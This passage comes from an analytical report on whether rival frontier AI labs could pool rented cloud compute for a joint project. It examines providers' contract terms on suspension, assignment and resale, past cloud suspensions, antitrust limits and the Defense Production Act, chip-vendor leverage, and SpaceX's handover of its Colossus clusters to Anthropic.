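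None of these clauses lets a provider suspend a customer just because it wants the chips back. But AWS's standard agreement of June 2026 allows it to end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. AWS can also end the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so a government might be able to cut off a lab's compute through its provider.

Google's 24-hour grace period gives customers less protection than it seems to, because its October 2025 terms also list acceptable-use violations among the general restrictions on customers, and Google can immediately suspend customers who breach those restrictions. Google Cloud's summary of changes from February to June 2026 does not mention the suspension clause. But ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online terms, detected an update in September that lets Google suspend customers who pay in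 arrears if it reasonably thinks they may not pay.

Microsoft's acceptable-use policy bans customers from using its online services "to replicate product functionality". Read literally, the ban could apply to a lab that rents Azure to build a competitor to Microsoft's AI assistants. OpenAI's signed contract presumably has different terms, since OpenAI would be unlikely to have promised Microsoft another $250 billion under that ban.

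Compensation is limited too. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or unavailable service, and generally caps other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year. Forlini reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If revenue fell in proportion to its compute, losing $11 billion of Amazon's machines for a year would cost Anthropic about $23 billion in sales. That is about twice the most it could claim under a similar cap.

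The standard terms are a poor guide to what the labs have signed. Any separately signed version overrides Google's standard terms, and a lab that promises Amazon $110 billion over ten years has probably not let Amazon end the contract on 30 days' notice. But large customers do not always get such protection, since Anthropic accepted SpaceX's right to end their contract on 90 days' notice. Negotiated contracts probably still let a provider suspend a lab for security reasons, because no cloud company would want to wait for a dispute over breach to be settled while an AI agent it hosted attacked its other customers.

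### Suspensions that have happened

AWS suspended the social network Parler on January 10, 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that AWS owed it 30 days' notice. On January 21 a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, partly because Parler had not denied breaking the rules. Parler came back with another host after about five weeks offline.

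Parler was a small customer under AWS's standard agreement. A frontier lab would have more lawyers and a negotiated contract, and its case would be stronger if it had followed the rules, but it might still lose weeks of computing before a court ruled.

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit is closer to a lab's situation, because the customer was large and important. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On September 25 Microsoft announced it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its other work for the ministry.

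Microsoft also said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. This fits Heim and colleagues' view that providers can enforce some rules with information they already have. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Azure within days of the August story. A lab could also copy its models and data to another provider, but it would need hundreds of thousands of available chips to keep working.

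In the third case, on May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, by mistake in an automated action that affected many accounts. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives a timeline from Railway's side. Google restored access to the account seven minutes after Railway filed an urgent request, but the machines, disks and network had to recover separately, and Railway's customers had problems for about eight hours.

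Railway also had its own machines and rented others from AWS. These kept running, but users could no longer reach them because the system that directed traffic to them was on Google Cloud. A lab with several suppliers could fail in the same way if its scheduling software depended on one supplier.

*Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026) reported that Railway spent more than $10 million with Google. Even if Railway spent that in a single year, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google are more than a thousand times as large. Google probably has extra safeguards against suspending Anthropic by accident, but it is hard to be sure because Google had not publicly explained Railway's suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage.

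### The case that providers are in control

The FTC's report is the most detailed official account of the cloud companies' influence over labs. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff found that the cloud companies had large stakes in the labs and rights to some of their revenue, and that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds.

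Some cloud providers had more extensive rights. At least one received advance notice of its partner lab's important decisions. At least one lab could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One provider could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, which would help it judge how much a delay would hurt the lab.

The providers had also thought about what they would do if a partnership failed. One noted in an internal document that it could use or resell the infrastructure it had built for its partner. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work alone.

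A lab would find it much harder to split from its cloud provider suddenly than gradually. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

All this is evidence that a provider could pressure a lab, but the FTC staff did not find that one had cut its partner's compute. Their main concern about access was that a cloud company might limit compute for labs other than its partner. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, before OpenAI gained the right to buy from Microsoft's competitors. Commissioner Ferguson, joined by another commissioner, dissented from part of the report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The law firm Troutman considers the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

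Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use cloud providers' control over compute to regulate AI developers. Few companies have data centers large enough for frontier AI, so a regulator could work through them, much as governments rely on banks to check customers' identities and stop illegal payments. Providers would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, and check that customers were doing what they had reported. They could also refuse compute to a developer that broke the rules, for example by training a very large model without a required license.

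The proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting duties that Heim and colleagues wanted to extend, but it doesn't affect their technical argument. A lab could also avoid scrutiny by splitting its work among several providers, so Heim and colleagues want common reporting standards. They would also apply the rules to companies that use their own compute, but in practice Google, Meta and SpaceX would then be policing their own labs.

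A regulator could use this system to stop a lab that refused to join a joint project. The machines would then stand idle or go back to the provider, and the project would still need a contract to use them.

### The case that labs are in control

The main reason to doubt that a large provider would cut off a lab is the money it would lose. If Amazon took back the capacity that Anthropic pays at least $11 billion a year for and resold it at twice the price, it would earn an extra $11 billion a year. But Amazon's loans to Anthropic and preferred stock in the company were worth about $239 billion at the end of September 2026. A 5% fall in their value would cost Amazon about $12 billion, and losing a main supplier could easily reduce Anthropic's value by more than 5%.

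Other suppliers depend on the labs in different ways. Microsoft profits from OpenAI as both a shareholder and a supplier. Oracle has borrowed heavily and needs its OpenAI contract at least as much as OpenAI does.

Amazon also needs customers for its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that if half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025 went to Trainium2, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's installed Trainium2 capacity. Few other companies had software ready for those chips. OpenAI's later order for 2 GW of Trainium capacity makes Amazon less dependent on Anthropic, because another large customer might now take the machines.

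SpaceX would lose much less by cutting Anthropic off, because almost any developer could use the Nvidia chips it rents out. It is the most likely of Anthropic's large suppliers to take back its compute for ordinary business reasons.

Having several suppliers helps a lab negotiate, since a provider that treats it badly can lose the lab's next order. But a lab whose software runs on several suppliers' chips still needs spare machines to move to. If Amazon had cut off Anthropic's access to Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's other suppliers had no machines to spare, Anthropic would have lost about half its capacity.

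Large customers have fared better than small ones in past chip shortages. One provider complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were using too many of its scarce chips. In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. This record is less reassuring for a lab when the provider's own AI team wants the same chips.

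A frontier lab is probably safe from a deliberate and complete cutoff by Amazon, Google or Microsoft in the normal course of business. The providers have more control over how soon the lab gets new machines. A short delay would do little damage to the value of their shares in the lab, and they could blame it on late construction or a missing shipment. They could also act quickly in a security emergency or under a legal order, when the usual commercial costs would matter less.

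### What evidence would settle it

The signed contracts would be the best evidence. If they let the provider take back capacity for its own use, even if it had to pay a large fee, that would be strong evidence of provider control. The labs would be much better protected if the contracts ruled out suspension without an independent decision and made late delivery expensive. The cap on damages also matters. If Anthropic's contract limited Amazon's liability to a year's fees, a project with enough money could offer Amazon more than that to break the contract, although courts sometimes set such limits aside when a company acts in bad faith.

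Delivery records would show whether cloud providers favor their own AI teams over the labs they supply. An investigator could compare how late chips reached a lab with how late they reached the provider's teams. If the delays were similar, a general shortage would be the likely explanation, but if only the lab's chips were late, that would suggest the provider had favored its own teams.

A lab could test its independence by shutting off one supplier for a day and measuring how much work it could still do. It would learn whether its scheduling software kept running, how quickly jobs restarted elsewhere, and how many customers it had to turn away. The results would probably differ between training, which can resume from a saved copy of the model, and serving users, who notice an outage immediately.

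## Whose consent would rival labs need to pool rented capacity?

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run one project on the compute they rent, the number of suppliers whose consent they needed would depend mainly on who held the contracts. If the project took over the contracts, nearly every supplier would have to agree. If each lab kept its own contracts and ran the project's work itself, many suppliers might have no say, but the labs would have to trust each other with their code. Competition law could still block the plan even if every supplier accepted it.

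The labs could not easily start by comparing contracts. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, makes even the existence of the deal confidential. OpenAI can show the terms to staff and advisers who need them to carry out the contract, but not to a rival lab. CoreWeave later filed a redacted version, but the prices are in separate order forms. Competitors who swap prices also risk breaking antitrust law, so the labs would probably have outside lawyers read both sets of contracts.

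Some purchases also involve more than one supplier. Anthropic will get its latest TPU expansion partly through Google's cloud and partly through Broadcom (Google Cloud, 2026), so transferring all of it would require negotiating separately with each company.

### Handing over a contract

An assignment passes one party's rights to someone else, but usually leaves that party liable for its debts. If Anthropic assigned its Amazon contract to the project and the project stopped paying, Amazon could still bill Anthropic. A novation replaces the party, so the project would take on both the rights and the debts. Amazon would have to agree, since it would be giving up its claim on Anthropic. A lab that wants to escape its minimum payments therefore needs a novation or some other release.

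The terms that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft publish for ordinary customers restrict assignment. So do CoreWeave's signed contract with OpenAI and its December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta.

| Contract | Assignment by the customer | Change in the customer's ownership | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS standard terms, 2026 | Needs AWS's written consent | No rule in the assignment clause | No resale |
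| Google Cloud standard terms, 2026 | Needs written consent, except to an affiliate | Customer must tell Google within 30 days | Customer can authorize outside users |
| Microsoft standard terms, 2019 | Needs Microsoft's consent | No rule in the assignment clause | No renting, lending or resale, with some exceptions |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI, 2025 | Needs consent, except to an affiliate or in a merger or similar deal | Merger exception, followed by a redacted sentence | No renting or resale unless both agree |
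| CoreWeave and Meta, 2023 | Needs consent | CoreWeave can terminate if its direct competitor takes over Meta | No renting or leasing without written approval |

Both CoreWeave contracts also bar either side from "unreasonably" withholding consent to an assignment. CoreWeave could reasonably refuse a new customer that might not pay, but a refusal meant only to extract a large fee would be harder to defend.

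The exceptions in OpenAI's contract cover only a transfer of the agreement "in its entirety", so OpenAI couldn't use them to give the project half of the machines. Suppliers do split contracts for their own purposes, though. According to Boardroom Alpha's copy of a CoreWeave loan agreement, one part of an earlier OpenAI contract, called Phoenix 1, now belongs to a company that borrowed against it, while OpenAI remains the customer.

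AWS (2024) consents in advance to one kind of transfer, in which a customer hands an entire account to another company. Discounts do not move with the account unless they also apply to the new owner. The transfer must not be a way to "arbitrage, avoid, or profit from pricing commitments", and AWS alone decides whether it is. A joint project could therefore quickly take over the data and settings in an Anthropic account, but it probably would not get Anthropic's prices, and Anthropic would still owe its minimum spend. The rules exclude government entities, so a government-run project would need separate permission.

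### When a lab gets a new owner

A change-of-control clause applies when somebody buys the customer but the customer remains the same company. Without one, a buyer can often avoid the assignment rules by making the lab a subsidiary, because the lab still holds its contracts and so has assigned nothing. A Delaware court accepted this reasoning in 2013 in a dispute between Meso Scale and Roche. Courts elsewhere have not always agreed, and each cloud contract specifies which state's law applies.

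Google's standard terms require only notice after a change of control. But they also let Google end its cloud service agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it could drop a customer if it disliked the new owner. Anthropic's negotiated contract probably removes that right.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave is stricter, with a clause that covers a takeover of Meta by one of CoreWeave's direct competitors. If SpaceX bought Meta, CoreWeave could argue that the clause applied, because SpaceX also rents out chips. The clause would not apply if Meta bought SpaceX's AI lab, because Meta would still have the same owners. The notice period for ending the contract, which CoreWeave redacted, could determine whether Meta had time to find other machines.

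The redaction matters more in OpenAI's contract, where CoreWeave removed the sentence right after the one that lets either company assign the agreement in a merger. In Meta's older contract, the clause about direct competitors comes at nearly the same point, so the missing sentence may contain a similar limit. If so, a merger could be harder than the visible text suggests.

Even less is public about Anthropic's cloud contracts. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits filed with the October prospectus includes a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but no contract for cloud services. Outsiders therefore can't check who must approve an assignment of the three contracts under which Anthropic owes at least $276 billion.

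An Anthropic merger would normally need approval from the board, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the majority, and from the founders, who control most shareholder votes. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stock, so they would probably have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders.

### Sharing machines without transferring the contract

The labs could avoid assignment by keeping their contracts and letting the project use the machines. Limits on resale and sharing would then matter most. Microsoft's standard terms have the broadest limits, since a customer may not "rent, lease, lend, resell, transfer, or host" the service for third parties, apart from listed exceptions. Even lending machines to a rival for free would break this rule.

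A lab can still use rented machines to serve its own customers, which is how it sells access to its models. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave limits use to the business of OpenAI and its affiliates, but that business includes services OpenAI provides to customers. OpenAI could argue that training a model for the project was such a service, though CoreWeave might reply that it was in effect resale.

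Their dispute would probably depend on who operated the machines. Microsoft's terms allow a customer to provide a managed service if it keeps the "sole ability to access, configure, and administer" the underlying cloud service. The arrangement would look like a service if OpenAI's engineers ran the project's jobs and returned the results, but much more like a sublease if Anthropic's engineers got their own administrator logins. AWS's standard terms also forbid customers to transfer their logins to another company, although subcontractors working for the customer may use private keys.

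An affiliate could get access more simply. CoreWeave has to serve OpenAI's affiliates if OpenAI asks, and its contract defines an affiliate by control of more than 50% of the votes. A joint venture between OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify if OpenAI held 51% of the votes, but not if the two companies split them evenly.

Under Google's standard terms, whoever holds more than half of a company's votes or more than half of its equity controls it. If the labs gave OpenAI 51% of the venture's votes and Anthropic 51% of its equity, the venture could be OpenAI's affiliate under the CoreWeave contract and Anthropic's affiliate under Google's standard terms. This would work only if Anthropic's signed contract kept Google's definition, and Anthropic might not want to give OpenAI control of the votes. Meta's contract requires only 50% ownership and also recognizes control by contract, so an evenly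 split venture might count as Meta's affiliate.

If OpenAI shared the machines without permission, CoreWeave could not immediately suspend its service, because the contract permits suspension only in a few cases, such as legal orders, agreed maintenance and unpaid bills. To end the contract, CoreWeave would have to give notice of a serious breach and allow time to fix it. After ending it, CoreWeave would have to use its "best efforts" to sell or reassign the servers, and subtract the proceeds from what OpenAI owed. Under Meta's contract with CoreWeave, Meta would owe all the remaining fees minus any such proceeds.

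### Exclusive and preferred suppliers

Exclusivity terms can restrict either the supplier or the customer. Cerebras's agreement with OpenAI limits Cerebras's ability to work with some named OpenAI competitors or sell them certain products. If Anthropic is one of them, Cerebras might need a waiver before it could serve a joint venture that included Anthropic. OpenAI would presumably grant one for its own project, but it might want to keep the restriction on Anthropic's other work.

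Preferred suppliers would be a harder problem in a merger. OpenAI calls Microsoft's Azure its primary cloud. In its May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner". If these labels reflect binding promises about where new products launch or models are trained, the merged company would have to renegotiate at least one of those promises.

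### Three ways to structure the project

| Structure | Customer on the contracts | Supplier consent | Minimum-spend commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Each lab, now under a common owner | Often none or notice only, unless a change-of-control clause applies | Stay with each lab, so the merged group bears both sets |
| Joint venture that buys capacity from its parents | Each parent | Needed for resale, unless the venture is an affiliate or the parent runs the work | Stay with the parents, and the venture's payments help cover them |
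| Separate labs that lend each other time | Each lab | Needed if the borrower operates the machines, perhaps not if the lender does | Unchanged, and the lender's minimum still runs |

On the published terms, a merger needs the fewest supplier consents, but the merged company would have to pay for both labs' compute commitments. OpenAI's reported commitments and Anthropic's firm ones total roughly $1.3 trillion. The merged company couldn't cancel one lab's Microsoft contract just because the other lab had spare machines at Amazon.

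A joint venture lets the labs limit how much they contribute. Suppose Anthropic sold the venture a quarter of its minimum Amazon capacity, worth about $2.75 billion a year, and both labs funded the venture equally. OpenAI would in effect pay about $1.4 billion a year of Anthropic's Amazon bill. Amazon would probably count the capacity toward Anthropic's minimum as long as the work ran under Anthropic's account. If OpenAI left after a year, Anthropic would have to cover the full $2.75 billion a year again, so it would want OpenAI to promise payments for several years.

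The venture could instead take over its parents' contracts. Each supplier would have to agree to a novation, and the venture would owe the full contract minimums from its first day. It would also need enough money to satisfy the suppliers' lenders, some of whom could veto a new customer. These terms poorly suit a project that the labs want to try out first.

Lending computing time is the fastest way to start pooling and the easiest to stop. OpenAI could run a safety experiment for Anthropic in March, and Anthropic could run one for OpenAI in June. But if OpenAI operates the machines to avoid the rule against resale, Anthropic has to send OpenAI the code, and perhaps a model it spent billions of dollars training. Each lab would probably lend time for experiments on small or public models long before it let a competitor host its best one. Swaps would also be hard to value, because an hour on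 a TPU is worth little to a lab whose software runs only on Nvidia chips.

For a first project, I think the best of these options is a joint venture whose parent labs run its jobs. It needs fewer consents than transferring contracts, and it doesn't require the labs to merge before they know whether they can work together.

### What would a supplier want for its consent?

A supplier has good commercial reasons to agree. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), citing The Information, put Anthropic's share of Google's cloud backlog at more than 40%. Anthropic later disclosed a lower minimum, but it still equaled almost a quarter of Google's mid-2026 backlog. Google would much rather receive that money from a joint project than have the project weaken Anthropic and leave it unable to pay.

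A supplier that refused consent wouldn't get its chips back, because the lab would keep its contract. The supplier's bargaining power comes from what the project would gain by having the machines. If the labs could do most of the work without the supplier's consent, by running each other's jobs, they wouldn't pay much to get it.

The supplier would want at least enough compensation to cover its extra risk. Suppose a project took over Anthropic's Amazon contract with $100 billion left to pay, and that if the project defaulted, Amazon could resell the capacity for 70% of the contract price, losing $30 billion. If Amazon thought the project was two percentage points more likely than Anthropic to default in any year, its extra expected loss would be about $600 million in the first year, or roughly 5% of the annual minimum. Amazon could ask for a higher price, but it could also ask Anthropic to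 remain liable if the project failed to pay. That guarantee would remove most of the extra risk and cost nothing unless the project failed.

A supplier that competes with the labs would want more than a fee. Google might fear that a combined OpenAI and Anthropic would beat Gemini, and no reasonable fee would make up for that. It might accept a stake in the project or the right to sell the project's models through its cloud. The best guide to what such consent can cost is the $250 billion Azure order OpenAI placed when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. A joint project might likewise have to promise its suppliers new business, which would add to the commitments the labs already struggle to share.

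### Could competition law block the deal?

A merger would face review by the FTC or the Justice Department before it closed. The Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Large deals normally require a filing and a 30-day wait, which the agencies can extend by asking for more documents.

Under the two agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. If the labs' market shares matched their shares of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025, the index would have been about 2,200. A merger of OpenAI (28%) and Anthropic (19%) would have added about 1,100 points. A merger of Meta and SpaceX, whose labs had the smallest shares, would have added more than 300, so a merger of any two of the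 five would have been presumed harmful. The agencies would more likely use sales or users than compute, and the companies could try to rebut the presumption, but quick approval would be unlikely.

Labs that stay separate would have to comply with the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide customers, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most genuine joint ventures under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

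Sharing machines for a safety experiment should be fairly easy to defend, because it creates research that might not happen otherwise and each lab can keep competing. An agreement to stop training separate models is much riskier, because it removes the competition itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition was unsafe. Labs that agreed to slow down because they sincerely believed racing was dangerous would face the same objection.

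The National Cooperative Research and Production Act somewhat reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, successful plaintiffs can generally recover only their actual losses, though a court could still stop the project with an injunction.

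The act's protection does not cover promises to stay out of other research, except where they are needed to protect secrets or the venture's results. OpenAI and Anthropic could register a shared project to study how models deceive people, but they could not rely on the act to protect a promise to abandon their own next models.

Labs also lost some reassurance in December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a research venture on innovation grounds if at least three other independent groups could do comparable research. A venture between two of the five frontier labs could have met that test, but a venture between three could not, because only two labs would have remained outside it. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the next month,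 had opposed the withdrawal.

Since then, official support for cooperation has focused on sharing information. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a center where companies could exchange information about AI security threats. The labs have also cooperated on their own. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. These arrangements are useful precedents for a shared experiment, but the companies did not combine their compute or agree to slow down.

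### Antitrust protection for national defense

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law on industry's role in national defense, offers broader protection. It lets companies coordinate under a government-approved voluntary agreement, and gives them a defense if someone sues or prosecutes them under antitrust law for carrying it out. The process has several steps:

1. The president, or an official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defense or preparations for it. Officials consult the attorney general and the FTC before inviting companies to talks.

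2. Companies work out the agreement at meetings that officials chair and record. The government announces the meetings in advance, but can close them to protect secrets.

3. The responsible official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.

4. The agencies monitor what the companies do. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

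The process can be quick in an emergency. In May 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic, and the agreement took effect that August. An AI agreement could take longer, because officials would first have to decide how commercial AI development threatened national defense. They could make that case most easily for work on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

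Section 708 could protect coordination that the research act does not, including a joint limit on large training runs, if the approved agreement covered it. A lab would have to show that it had followed the agreement, and would lose the defense if it had acted to break antitrust law. Amazon, CoreWeave and other suppliers could also join, so that they and the labs could discuss prices and capacity under official supervision.

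Joining would be voluntary, so the agreement would not force a supplier to accept a new customer. The government's compulsory powers are in other parts of the DPA. But section 708 also provides a defense to breach-of-contract claims if action taken during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement was the main cause of the breach. If OpenAI let the project use CoreWeave's machines in those circumstances, OpenAI might not have to pay damages for breaking the rule against resale. It would still have to limit CoreWeave's losses as far as possible, and CoreWeave might still try to end the contract.

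## What would chip vendors and data center operators have to do?

Besides contracts and legal defenses, a joint project would need data center operators to free up clusters for it, and chip vendors to maintain those clusters and sell it new chips. A project running on Nvidia chips could operate for a long time with little help from Nvidia, but one running on TPUs or Trainium would depend on Google or Amazon from the start.

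### What a vendor controls after delivery

A company that buys Nvidia chips owns the hardware but only licenses the software. Its programs run on the chips through Nvidia's driver and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Anyone can download both for free, so a new user could accept the same terms as the old one. Some extra products, such as software for dividing one chip among several virtual machines, need a subscription, but a lab can train models without them.

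The licenses still give Nvidia some control over how owners use their chips. In late 2017 it changed the driver license for its GeForce gaming chips to forbid most use in data centers, and owners who wanted new drivers had to accept the change. Nvidia could put similar limits on its data center chips, but it is unlikely to because that would hurt its main business.

Nvidia has tighter control of firmware, the low-level software stored on a device. Its data center chips reject firmware that lacks Nvidia's digital signature, so only Nvidia can fix security flaws in the firmware. But a chip that is already running doesn't need new approval from Nvidia, and its owner can decline an update. Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. AMD also signs its firmware, but most of its programming software is open source, so a project could maintain much of that software without AMD.

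A shortage of spare parts would reduce a cluster's capacity slowly. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions that it attributed to faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 50 such interruptions a day. Many of these faults disappear after a restart. If one in five required a new part and the vendor supplied none, the cluster would lose about 3,600 chips a year, or 1.8%. The loss could be larger in newer racks, where one failure can idle neighboring chips.

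Nvidia's strongest leverage over a project would be deciding who gets new chips. World compute capacity has been growing about threefold a year, so a project that received no new chips would lose two-thirds of its share in twelve months. For chips outside the United States, export licenses and location checks could add to Nvidia's control.

### Why TPUs and Trainium depend more on their designers

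| Chips | Who usually runs them | Software | Repairs and spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Many cloud companies and labs | Mostly closed, but free to download | Nvidia and several server makers |
| AMD | Several cloud companies and Meta | Mostly open source | AMD and several server makers |
| Google TPU | Mostly Google, with Fluidstack due to run some for Anthropic | Partly open source, but closed Google software drives the chips | Google, and presumably Broadcom for racks it sells |
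| Amazon Trainium | Amazon | Partly open source, but Amazon maintains the essential tools | Amazon |

Amazon designs, owns, houses and repairs its Trainium chips. If a joint project bought the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, it would get about 700,000 chips that hardly anyone outside Amazon knows how to maintain. It would also need a support contract with Amazon covering spare parts, software updates and probably the staff who run the site now. A buyer of an Nvidia cluster could hire maintenance staff from dozens of companies.

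Much of the difficulty with TPUs is in the network. Google groups the chips in blocks of 64 and joins the blocks with optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light. It can connect up to 9,216 TPUv7 chips this way, and its control software can swap out a block that fails. A project that had the racks but not that software would struggle to train one large model on them.

These chips make up an estimated third of the five labs' compute, not counting the TPUs that Anthropic rented. About four-fifths of Google's fleet is TPUs. If DeepMind's share had the same mix, it was using about 1.3 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025, or 1.6 million if it used only TPUs. Epoch AI's median figures for Anthropic imply another 540,000 H100e of Trainium2.

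Whether that is an obstacle depends on who joins. A project that included DeepMind would presumably have Google's engineers and software. Anthropic can't bring Amazon's engineers. Even where it leases TPU racks through Broadcom, it will probably still need software from Google, which would compete with any project that left DeepMind out.

### Vendors as investors and guarantors

Nvidia has invested in several companies that use its chips, including OpenAI. It invested $800 million in Reflection AI, which rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Nvidia wrote in its annual report that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting cloud computing, and Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI. Nvidia therefore earns money from labs that buy few chips directly, and it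 does best when several of them compete for capacity.

A joint project might order fewer chips than its members would have ordered separately, and it could bargain harder over price. Nvidia would therefore have reason to favor labs that didn't join. Nvidia said in September 2025 that its investments would not affect supply to its other customers, but outsiders can't check this because Nvidia doesn't publish its delivery queue. A cautious project would want a contract with firm delivery dates and a penalty for missing them.

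Some vendors have an incentive to help because they have guaranteed labs' leases, as Nvidia has for OpenAI's Ohio campus and Broadcom has for chips that Anthropic will lease. If a lab gave up one of these leases, the guarantor would save money if a paying replacement moved in quickly, so it would have good reason to supply parts and technical support.

### How an operator hands over a cluster

Moving a working cluster to a new user takes six steps, some of which can overlap.

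1. End the current work. A training job can save its state and stop. For a model with a trillion parameters that state takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which fast storage can write in a few minutes. Services for customers take longer, because the lab needs working machines somewhere else before it can move its users.

2. Remove the old user's data. Deleting the keys to an encrypted drive makes its contents unreadable in seconds. But the lab will want to copy out anything it needs first, and 100 petabytes would take about nine days over a link that carries a terabit per second.

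3. Transfer administration. The operator cancels the old logins, reinstalls firmware and resets the small controllers that can restart a server remotely. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium altered the firmware of one of these controllers on a server it was renting from IBM, and found the alteration still there after IBM had reclaimed the machine. A leftover like that could let one lab spy on another.

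4. Connect the new user's network and storage. Code, training data and models all have to reach the site. This may take only days if the existing fiber has room, but laying new fiber can take months.

5. Approve the security. The new user needs to know who can enter the halls and which of the operator's staff can reach the machines. A commercial lab might settle this in a week or two. Federal approval for sensitive work has often taken many months.

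6. Test the cluster. Engineers run every chip at full load, measure the connections between them, and then run a familiar training job to see whether it is as fast as it should be. One bad cable can slow down thousands of chips.

The whole process would probably take two to eight weeks for a healthy Nvidia cluster whose operator already has outside customers. If the lab stays in charge of its machines and runs the project's jobs itself, it can skip most of steps 2 to 5. The project could then start on research machines within hours of its code and data arriving on site.

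### What happened at Colossus

At SpaceX's campuses around Memphis, one lab's cluster has passed to a competitor. xAI built Colossus 1 for its Grok models, and SpaceX acquired the site when it bought xAI in February 2026. On May 6, SpaceXAI announced in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic would have access to Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 H100, H200 and GB200 chips.

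Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get the capacity within the month. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for most paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool. This is weak evidence that the machines were ready, because Anthropic also credited its other recent compute deals and could have raised the limits before the new capacity arrived.

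The agreement soon covered more machines. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the agreement had expanded to Colossus 2, according to Verdict. SpaceX's prospectus, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) on May 20, already included both sites, with capacity increasing over May and June at a reduced fee. By June 12 the total was about 325,000 chips, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If the full fee began in July, SpaceX had given itself about eight weeks from the announcement to hand over all 325,000.

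It probably kept roughly to that schedule. If Anthropic is SpaceX's "Customer B", it paid an average of about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, more than the full monthly fee agreed in May. By then the two companies were adding still more capacity.

The eight weeks did not include interrupting or relocating a major training run at Colossus 1, which could have been the slowest step. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company's lab had already moved training to Colossus 2 before the deal, as Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

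SpaceX's second large deal allowed more time. Google signed on June 5 and can terminate if SpaceX fails to provide the chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). SpaceX therefore had 117 days to provide about a third as many chips as in the first deal, perhaps because it still had to install some of them. A joint project could ask for a similar deadline.

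Handing over a finished site is still much quicker than building one the usual way. SpaceX's *S-1/A* reports that the first cluster took 122 days to bring online at Colossus 1 and 91 days at Colossus 2, and cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center.

### Why SpaceX gave up Colossus 1

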